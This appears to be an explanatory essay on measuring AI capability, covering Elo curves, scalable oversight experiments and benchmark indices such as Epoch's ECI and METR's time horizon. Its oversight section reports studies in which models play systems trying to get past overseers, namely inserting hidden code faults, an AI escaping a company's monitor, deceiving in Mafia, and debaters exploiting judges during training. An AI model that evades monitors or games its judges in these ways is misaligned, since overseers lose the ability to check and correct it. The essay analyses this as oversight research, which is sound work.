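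Training can also stall without a decline. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one chess program's average rating, measured with 64 searches per move, rose by only 3 points between the first and second halves of a late 9-hour training period. With 400 searches per move, versions from late in training had ratings around 2700, more than 300 points higher than with 64. The program could therefore still play better chess, even though further training was adding very little.

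Agents that work on a problem for a long time can level off because of how they work. *When Agents Slow Down* tested four AI agents on 14 open-ended programming and research problems, with up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Some agents at first gained more than the 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation that independent attempts would give, but by the end all four were gaining less. They still had room to improve in a programming contest, where the best human experts kept improving for days and overtook them, and on a packing problem, where dividing the same number of tokens among three separate sessions gave a result 264 points better than one long session.

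The prompt can produce a plateau at the bottom. In Counting-to-21, each program had to read the full list of moves from one line of input and print a single number. A language model might know the winning strategy but write a program that misreads the list. Its program would lose to working ones, and its low rating would look like a failure to understand the game. Evaluators could separate the two problems by first checking whether each program runs and makes legal moves. They could also have the models play directly, without writing code.

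Training data could affect the upper plateau, since explanations of Nim are common and a model may remember the strategy instead of working it out. Its rating in this game would be the same either way. One test would be to change the target to 23 and let players add up to 6. The key counts are then 2, 9, 16 and 23, so a program that had only memorized the original numbers would lose to one that had worked out the new ones.

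## What rating curves predict about weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

Engels and colleagues designed the two-plateau curve to study scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. If AI becomes more capable than any person, people may need help checking it from weaker systems that they already trust. Rating curves can be used to predict how often such checks would succeed.

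### A separate rating for each role

The researchers treat oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a system instructed to get past it, called the Houdini. Each model plays both roles and gets a separate rating for each, because the roles require different skills and one may be easier than the other.

With a single rating per model, the Elo formula always predicts an even game between a model and a copy of itself. If a model instead has two ratings, 1200 as overseer and 1000 as the overseen system, the formula predicts that it will win 76% of the time when overseeing a copy of itself.

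Werewolf, one of the games in Kaggle's Game Arena, needs separate ratings for the same reason. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain that ordinary Elo ratings mix a model's skill with how often its assigned roles win. They used about 31,000 games to estimate how well each model did in each role. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, ranked in the middle overall but did poorly as the Seer, a villager with private information about other players.

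Plotting the two ratings against general capability gives two lines for each game. If the overseer and the overseen system both gain 100 Arena points, the overseer's lead changes by

100 × (overseer's slope − overseen system's slope)

If the overseers' line is steeper, the overseer's lead therefore grows when both sides improve equally. If only the overseen system improves, the lead shrinks by 100 times that system's slope, however steep the overseer's line is. Oversight works best when overseers have a steep line and the systems they check have a flat one.

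### The slopes in four games

Engels and colleagues measured both lines in four games:

- In **Mafia**, five villagers try to identify and vote out a sixth player who is secretly the Mafia. The villagers are the overseers.
- In **Debate**, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides who is right. The judge is the overseer.
- In **Backdoor Code**, one model adds a hidden fault to a working program, and the overseer checks the code.
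- In **Wargames**, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, and another plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides who won.

| Game | Overseer's rating as capability rises | Overseen system's rating as capability rises | Side that progress favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | Overseer |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | Overseer |
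| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | Overseen system |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | Overseer |

The Debate result depends on the question set. The slopes in the table come from 20 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on a fourth, BoolQ, the judges' ratings were mostly flat too.

In Backdoor Code, overseers started with higher ratings, so the overseen side was catching up. Stronger models more often produced a fault that worked, but a given overseer caught their working faults about as often as it caught those of weaker models. The overseen side's steep slope therefore doesn't show that stronger models were better at deceiving the overseer.

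The Wargames slopes are harder to interpret because the same narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided every game. A flat line for the overseen side could mean that greater capability didn't help, or that the narrator couldn't recognize a better plan. The paper describes this line as mostly constant, but Engels and colleagues write in their online summary that it rises slowly.

### Overseeing in steps

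A weak overseer may have little chance against a much stronger system, but it could check one that is only slightly stronger. If the check succeeds, that system becomes trusted and checks the next one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and it works only if every step succeeds.

Let G be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final system, called the target. Let D be the target's rating at the game minus the first overseer's. If both lines have a slope of 1 and the n steps are equal in size, the chance that all of them succeed is

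p(n) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n)

The expression D − G + G/n is the overseen system's lead in each step. If the two systems were equally capable, this lead would be D − G. The overseen system is G/n points more capable than its overseer, and with a slope of 1 this adds G/n points to the lead. The rest of the formula converts the lead into the overseer's chance of winning one step and multiplies the chances for all n steps.

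Suppose G is 800 and D is 0, so the target is far more capable than the first overseer in general but equal to it at the game. A single check has a 50% chance of success. With two steps, each overseer leads by 400 points and wins 91% of the time, so the chance of winning both is 83%. With five steps, each overseer leads by 640 points and wins 97.6% of the time, so the chance of winning all five is 88%.

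The benefit depends on how strongly the game favors the overseer when both sides are equally capable. That advantage is G − D. For the same general gap of 800:

| Steps | Overseer's advantage 800 (D = 0) | Overseer's advantage 400 (D = 400) | No advantage (D = 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 33% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85% | 23% | below 0.1% |

Adding steps eventually lowers the overall chance of success because every check can fail. In the first column, smaller steps bring each overseer's lead closer to 800 points but never above it. Each check therefore still fails about 1% of the time, and with 50 steps the overall chance of success falls to 58%. When the overseer has no advantage at equal capability, it is more likely to lose than win at every step, so a single step is best.

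If the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps is about G/174, which is between four and five for a gap of 800.

According to the formula, if D stays at 0 and G rises from 400 to 800, the best chance of success rises from 58% to 88%, but this doesn't mean that more capable systems are easier to oversee. Keeping D fixed assumes that the extra 400 points of general capability made the target no better at the game, which is possible only if the game favors the overseer more.

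Developers would also have to repeat the process as they build new systems. If each repetition has an independent 88% chance of success, the chance of never failing drops below half by the sixth.

### The estimates for a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues applied this method to the lines from their four games, using each game's own slopes and the best number of steps. For a target 400 Arena points above the first overseer, Engels and colleagues give these chances of success:

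| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Another version of the paper gives slightly different figures, 51.4% for Debate and 9.8% for Wargames. This difference matters much less than the assumptions behind the figures.

The Arena ratings of the 14 models spanned only 274 points, so estimating results at a gap of 400 means extending the lines at least 126 points beyond the models tested. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest overseen models won no more than about half their games against the weakest overseers. The overseen system's lead would have to grow by about 380 points to reduce an overseer's chance of winning from 50% to 10%. The 10.0% estimate relies heavily on the steep line continuing to rise at the same rate.

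Small errors in a slope also become large over 400 points. Suppose the ratings for one role typically differ from the fitted line by 100 points. With 14 models in this range, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.34, which amounts to roughly 140 rating points over a 400-point gap. That error could turn a 10% chance into 5% or 20%. Companies have since released stronger models, so evaluators could now test gaps of about 400 points directly.

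The 51.7% chance of success in Debate is much higher than in the other games, but it is hardly better than a coin flip. According to the online summary, success in these games falls quickly toward zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 Arena points. This can't be right for the best strategy in Debate, because a single judge who ignored the debaters and guessed would still succeed half the time.

Mafia has a similar floor. Villagers who ignored the discussion and voted at random would win about 47% of games that begin with a night, when the Mafia removes a player, and about 38% of games that begin with a vote. The estimate of 13.5% is well below both. Straight lines have no such floor, so they can predict results worse than guessing. Weak villagers could do worse than chance if they believed the Mafia player, but an evaluator could replace them with random voters.

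The calculation also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Suppose five steps each have a 97.6% chance of success. If the same rare weakness caused every failure, all five would succeed or fail together, and the overall chance would be 97.6% instead of the 88% that multiplying gives. Dependence could also lower the overall chance, because a model that passes an imperfect check might be a less reliable overseer than the formula assumes, which would make the next step more likely to fail.

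Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of oversight, and they acknowledge that their games do not immediately extend to several steps. An overseer's win also doesn't make the losing model trustworthy enough to oversee the next one. There is little real-world experience to compare with the estimates, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

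### What a plateau would change

The estimates for the four games assume that neither side's rating levels off. The earlier example, with G at 800 and D at 0, shows how much this could matter. Suppose one side's rating stops rising once a model is 400 general points above the first overseer:

| | One step | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plateau | 50% | 83% | 88% |
| Plateau for overseers | 50% | 83% | 81% |
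| Plateau for overseen systems | 91% | 90% | 93% |

If overseers' ratings reach a plateau, later overseers are no better than the ones before them, while the systems they check keep improving. Five steps then work slightly worse than two. Adding steps doesn't help, because some overseer has to check the target and no overseer's rating can rise above the plateau. If the target were another 400 points more capable, even the best overseer would have only a 50% chance of succeeding in the last step.

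A plateau for overseen systems has the opposite effect. The target is no better at the game than a much weaker system, so the first overseer has a 91% chance of success when checking it directly, and larger capability gaps would not reduce that chance further.

Measurements on existing models may not show which side will level off first, because a plateau could begin just above the strongest one.

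### What later experiments found

Engels and colleagues prompted their models to act as adversaries but did not train them to, and training could remove the flat line for debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which a weaker model judged a stronger one during training, concludes that debaters will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes unless developers add restrictions. A more capable debater might then gain much more from its capability than the 2025 experiment suggests.

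Other experiments have found that stronger systems are harder to oversee. *FormalJudge* (2026) used four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 language model to judge deception by agents of the same four sizes, making 16 pairs. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, and small judges did worse than large ones. Results improved when the judge only extracted individual facts and a logic program worked out what followed from them. With this method, even the smallest judge was accurate on the largest agents. How the work of judging is divided can therefore matter as much as the capability gap.

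The evidence is mixed on which side benefits more from greater capability in games of hidden identity. *Among Us* (2025) gives each model separate Elo ratings for deception and detection, and finds that leading models are relatively better at deceiving than at detecting, the reverse of what the Mafia slopes would suggest. The games and models differ, so this finding doesn't show that the Mafia result was wrong, but it is a reason not to apply the Mafia slopes to other games.

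Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, split the roles further. In their four-player version of Mafia, a detective knows who the mafioso is and has to convince a villager. They predict the result with

log-odds that the Mafia wins = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at sharing what they know, and v is how well the villager responds to the difference between d and m. If d is 1 higher than m, the Mafia wins 27% of games when v is 1 and 12% when v is 2. When v is 0, the villager is guessing and the Mafia wins half the games.

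Costa and Vicente fitted the formula to 14,000 games among 10 models. Its squared prediction error on combinations of models left out of the fit was about 77% lower than that of always predicting 50%. The errors were largest where the formula gave the Mafia a high chance of winning, which is also where a weak overseer facing a strong system would be.

General capability was a poor predictor of detection skill in these games. The small model Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time as the villager, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. A developer who chose an overseer by its general rating could pick the wrong model.

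The size of the capability gap also does not determine whether a debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge decide whether it was correct. In two pairings on programming problems, the stronger model could solve about 9 percentage points more problems than the judge. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 14.0 points in one pairing and by 1.4 points in the other, a gain that could easily be chance.

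Debate helped in three of the five pairings tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but the critic's advantage over the judge at evaluating solutions seems to be a better predictor of whether debate helps than a gap in overall ability.

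Debate may also work least well for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which the two stronger models try to resolve their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge was 6.3% more accurate on average with the collaborative format, while two more capable judges were 3.7% and 2.8% less accurate. So a slope measured with one format may not apply to another.

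Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people and AI models judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. With two answers to choose from, 57.6% is equivalent to a lead of only about 53 Elo points for the debater defending the true answer. Results for AI judges were mixed. In a test that did not give them a starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

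## Ratings calculated from benchmark answers

Ratings can be calculated from benchmark answers, as well as from games or people's votes, by treating each question as an opponent. A model wins if it answers the question correctly and loses if it doesn't. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compare this to chess puzzles, which have Elo ratings just as players do.

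### A question as an opponent

Item response theory is the branch of test theory that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that a test-taker of ability X correctly answers a question of difficulty Y is

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(Y − X))

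Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this differs from the Elo formula only in its units. One unit of ability is about 174 Elo points. If a question has a difficulty of 1500 on the Elo scale, a model rated 1700 should answer it correctly 76% of the time.

When all the questions on a test are equally difficult, a model's score gives its rating directly. A model that scores 50% has even odds against each question, and one that scores 33% has odds of 1 to 2. The first model therefore has twice the Bradley-Terry strength of the second, which is a lead of about 120 Elo points.

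Each contest is between a model and a question. Two models can be compared because they have answered the same questions, or questions linked to each other through other models. One-sided results cause the same problems as in chess. A model that answers every question correctly has no finite rating, and a question that every model gets wrong has no finite difficulty.

### Discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that extra ability helps equally on every question. In practice, some questions separate strong from weak test-takers sharply, while others depend more on luck or on an unrelated skill. A second version of the formula gives each question its own discrimination, a:

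chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(X − Y)))

A model that is one unit above a question's difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time if the question's discrimination, a, is 1, and 88% of the time if a is 2. Including discrimination in the formula usually fits the data better, but the ratings lose a useful property of chess ratings, where a 100-point lead multiplies a player's odds by the same amount against every opponent. The same lead in ability is instead worth more on some questions than on others.

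Benchmarks can differ in discrimination even if every question follows the Elo formula. Suppose all the questions on one benchmark have a difficulty of 1500, while on another, half are at 1100 and half at 1900. A model rated 1500 scores 50% on both. A model rated 1600 scores 64% on the first but only 55% on the second. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that someone writing 1,000 questions can make them similar in difficulty, to measure a narrow range of ability precisely, or vary the difficulty, to cover a wide range with more noise.

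### Guessing and faulty questions

Scores don't always run from 0% to 100%. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses gets about 25%. If 3% of the questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, a model that is always right gets 97%. Adding a floor c and a ceiling d to the formula gives

score = c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(X − Y)))

If a is 1, a score of s puts the model this far above the test's difficulty in Elo points:

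gap = 400 × log10((s − c)/(d − s))

With limits of 25% and 97%, the midpoint is 61%, where the score is 36 percentage points from both ends and the gap is zero. At 62% the fraction is 37/35, which gives a gap of about 10 points. At 95% the fraction is 70/2, or 35, and at 96% it is 71/1, or 71. The rise from 95% to 96% therefore adds about 123 Elo points to the gap, roughly 13 times as much as the rise from 61% to 62%.

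| Rise in score | Elo points if scores run from 0% to 100% | Elo points if scores run from 25% to 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 26% to 27% | 9 | 123 |
| 61% to 62% | 7 | 10 |
| 90% to 91% | 20 | 29 |
| 95% to 96% | 41 | 123 |

Ratings near the top are very sensitive to the ceiling. With a floor of 25%, a model that scores 96% is rated 740 Elo points above the test's difficulty if the ceiling is 97%, but only 500 points above it if the ceiling is 100%. The ceiling depends on the share of faulty questions, which evaluators seldom know that precisely. Chance also affects ratings more near the ceiling. On a test of 1,000 questions with a 97% ceiling, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points at a score of 95%, or roughly 60 Elo points, compared with about 15 Elo points at a score of 61%.

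### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI applies this method to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, treats each benchmark as a single question and uses a model's average score on it, because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. The formula is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

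Ho and colleagues first fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but most models had scores on enough of the same benchmarks to connect them. The formula fitted reasonably well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

The data don't determine the zero of this scale or the size of its unit. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore needs two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, whereas an Elo scale needs one.

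In November 2026 Epoch changed how it fits the formula. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. They also report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169.

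Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. The formula predicts these scores for models from different parts of the index:

| Model | ECI | Predicted score on ARC-AGI | Predicted score on WeirdML |
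|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 | 2% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 72% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 99.3% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 99.8% | 91% |

ARC-AGI separates Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 much better than WeirdML does, but it barely separates the top two models. A 5-point ECI lead is equivalent to about 180 Elo points on ARC-AGI and about 70 on WeirdML, so no single rate converts ECI into Elo.

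The new version also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues put this at 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. Unlike an expected score, this probability depends on how precisely Epoch has measured the gap between the models, so it can reach 99% even when the gap is small. An expected score of 99% would mean an enormous gap.

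A high ECI doesn't guarantee good results outside the benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Linking easy and hard benchmarks

The index is mainly meant to compare models that no single benchmark can measure. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 and the original GPT would both score 0% on a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 is far more capable. At the top of the scale, o1 and o3 would both come close to a perfect score on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

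A model of intermediate ability can connect an easy benchmark to a hard one. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.15. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark and almost nothing on the hard one, while Model C scores almost 100% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. Neither benchmark alone can measure the gap between A and C. Model B scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one, which puts it about 14.6 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 14.6 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore about 29 points harder, and C is about 29 points ahead of A.

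This method works like a ladder of chess engines and has the same weakness. If B had scored 95% and 5%, the estimated gap between A and C would be 39 points, so changing each of B's scores by 5 percentage points moves C's rating by 10 points. Several models in the middle would make the link more reliable. If no model had a useful score on both benchmarks, the gap could be any size.

The index's precision falls toward both ends of the scale. In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, the 90% interval for GPT-5.1 was 2.3 points wide. It was 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which was near the top, and 39 points wide for a small StableLM model from 2023. Some of this pattern comes from the anchors, since GPT-5's score is set at 150 by definition, which also removes much of the uncertainty from the scores of models close to it.

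### When the hardest benchmarks fill up

Adding harder benchmarks extends the range, but only until models master them. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% by September 2026.

For a test of a given length and slope, a score of 97.6% estimates a model's ability about a third as precisely as a score of 50%. If a stronger model scored 100%, its rating would depend on other benchmarks on which it scored below 100%.

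The index has no theoretical maximum, but the supply of hard benchmarks limits it in practice. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after adjusting them for each benchmark's limits. A model that scored above 90% on almost every benchmark would therefore have no ECI until someone wrote harder tests.

Perfect scores also require an arbitrary choice, like deciding how many imaginary draws to give an undefeated chess player. Epoch's new fitting method can't use scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Changing 100% to 99.9% implies odds of 999 to 1, while changing it to 99% would imply only 99 to 1. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

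Most models score close to zero on new benchmarks at first, and Ho and colleagues think this leads the fit to overestimate the benchmarks' difficulty.

### Rating test cases and models together

*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates individual test cases, such as an image to label, a question to answer or a traffic situation for a driving program, instead of whole benchmarks. It uses six datasets covering vision, language and action, with 7 to 20 models or humans for each.

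The method first converts each result into a match score between 0 and 1, so it can handle measures other than right and wrong. Every model and test case starts with the same rating. After each match between a model and a test case, the method updates both ratings and their uncertainties with the Glicko formulas. A model loses more points for failing an easy test case than for failing a hard one.

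The ratings then predict how any model will do on any test case. They also measure how far a model is from mastering a task. Sun and colleagues compare the model with a hypothetical system that reaches a chosen success rate on the hardest case in the dataset. To get that case right 90% of the time, the system needs a rating 382 points above the case's rating, and for 99% it needs 798 points. The distance left is the hypothetical system's rating minus the model's.

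This distance depends on the rating of the hardest test case, which is one of the least certain ratings. A test case plays at most 20 matches, one for each model or human. Even if it wins half of them, its rating has a standard error of about 78 points when answers are scored as either right or wrong. If every model fails it, its reported rating depends on its starting rating and how many matches it played. The distance is therefore better suited to tasks where at least a few models can solve the hardest cases.

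### METR's time horizon

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures difficulty in another way. It times how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then records which tasks a model can do. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is

chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the formula for the Epoch index, with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty, except that METR measures difficulty directly instead of estimating it from the models' results.

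If α is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t), which is the Bradley-Terry model with minutes as the measure of strength. An AI model with a horizon of 60 minutes would succeed at two-hour tasks 33% of the time and at 15-minute tasks 80% of the time.

The main advantage of METR's time horizon, noted in a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, is that a horizon of two hours has a clear meaning, whereas an ECI of 150 means little by itself. The two measures are closely related, though. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon.

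The horizon also becomes uncertain at the top of its range. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, estimating its horizon requires extending the curve beyond them.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Elo ratings are an interval scale for the log-odds of winning, because equal rating gaps mean equal differences in log-odds. Lewis argues that none of these measures is an interval scale for AI capability, and that claims about the size of an advance or the speed of progress therefore have no firm basis.

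In his most striking example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, had one of 719 minutes.

| Scale | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in minutes | 293 | 719 | 426 |
| Doublings, starting from one minute | 8.2 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| ECI | 150 | 155 | 5 |

If capability rises in proportion to minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On the Epoch index, the same step was about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

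Lewis concedes that this may be a "cheap shot". The estimates are uncertain at that length, and if the horizon is instead the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, the step was only 40% as large as all the earlier ones together. But the same problem arises whenever a horizon more than doubles, because the latest step in minutes is then larger than all the earlier ones together.

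Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this conclusion, and Lewis offers a reason to prefer it. The time people need for a task seems to rise exponentially with its difficulty, so an exponential trend in minutes may reflect how people work more than how AI is improving. The minutes also depend on who did the tasks. METR hired people to do some of the tasks so it could time them, and found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast. If everyone in the sample had taken twice as long, every horizon would be twice as long, but the number of doublings between models would be the same.

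Lewis takes seriously the argument that minutes are the better scale because employers pay for labor by the hour, but finds the link to economic value loose. In METR's studies, AI's effect on software engineers' productivity ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, over a period when AI time horizons rose from about one hour to five.

#### The assumed curve

The spacing between models on the Epoch index comes from the curve that converts scores into capability. On the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 88% counts twice as much as a rise from 27% to 50%. If the curve were instead a straight line between two plateaus, it would count about 1.7 times as much. On the test with a 97% ceiling, a rise from 95% to 96% counts 13 times as much as a rise from 61% to 62% under the logistic curve, but the two would count equally under the straight line.

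We can't tell from the data which curve is right. Lewis cites a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the clipped line explained 86.8%. The curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where scores are noisiest. Chess had a similar dispute over the logistic and bell curves, but statisticians could use millions of games to study it.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall trend, because most reasonable curves would produce a similar one. He is more concerned that the index uses the same curve for every benchmark, only shifted and stretched. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all rise with capability in the same way. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

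Even a perfect set of questions wouldn't fully answer his objection. If every benchmark had the same discrimination, the simple Rasch model would apply and the index would be an interval scale for the log-odds of answering correctly, but being good at answering mathematics questions is not quite the same as being good at mathematics. The difference matters less in chess, where being good mostly means winning games.

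#### The choice of benchmarks

The choice of benchmarks may also affect how fast AI appears to improve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It says this is consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024, and links both to the rise of reasoning models. A later Epoch AI analysis found that the best score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for others.

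Lewis suggests that both accelerations could come from a change in the tests. From 2024 onward, many new benchmarks required several steps of reasoning, and such tests tend to have higher discrimination. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one with 97% accuracy per step completes it 54% of the time. Lewis found that benchmarks in the index from 2024 onward had about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. METR's tasks change in a similar way, from very short actions to longer projects.

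The formula should correct for higher discrimination, since it estimates a slope for each benchmark. This correction is reliable only if the benchmarks' curves share the same shape. Lewis also notes an odd result in METR's data that suggests the correction is imperfect. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

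This evidence is suggestive but weak, as Lewis says. WeirdML showed no acceleration, which fits his explanation, but it is only one benchmark. The newer tests might have higher discrimination and the formula might correct for it properly, in which case the acceleration is real. Epoch could test the idea by scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before it, but with less data, any change in speed would be harder to see.

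#### What Epoch and METR claim

Epoch AI claims more than Lewis thinks the data allow. It describes the ECI scale as linear and says that "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also says that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI, and that changes in the slope of the trend indicate faster or slower progress.

In an early result, Ho and colleagues found that the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been less impressed by GPT-5. They suggested that the many models released in between had made the change less noticeable, or that the estimates for older models were unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes of both gaps are mostly products of the formula. Choosing between these explanations would require an independent measure of how large the gaps were.

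Lewis says METR has repeatedly warned that success on its fairly tidy tasks doesn't translate directly into other kinds of work. But he adds that readers still take the chart as evidence that AI capability is growing exponentially, which treats minutes as an interval scale even if they ignore the exact values.

Some readers of Lewis's essay thought the dispute was smaller than it seemed. One commented that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with him. Another pointed out that steady growth in ECI and exponential growth in time horizons are the same trend in different units. Lewis makes the same point, and it is correct, but it doesn't show which units match capability.

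### What the order of models can still show

Even if only the order of the models is reliable, the index can show that one is more capable than another, as long as the gap is larger than the uncertainty. It can also show how many months one model is behind others, because this depends only on when an earlier model reached the same level. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out in July 2026. The best score had first passed that level in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Stretching or squeezing any part of the scale would not change this figure, but Kimi K3's score is itself uncertain, and its 90% interval corresponds to a delay of about three to seven months.

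The order of the models can't show how fast AI is improving. Lewis imagines a company with a much stronger model that it hasn't released. If the company releases it directly, the top of the ranking rises by one place. If it releases 100 small upgrades on the way, the top rises by 100 places, although the final model is the same.

Even the order of the models depends on which skills are counted. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra entered the index at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four ratings instead of one. It finds that AI models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.
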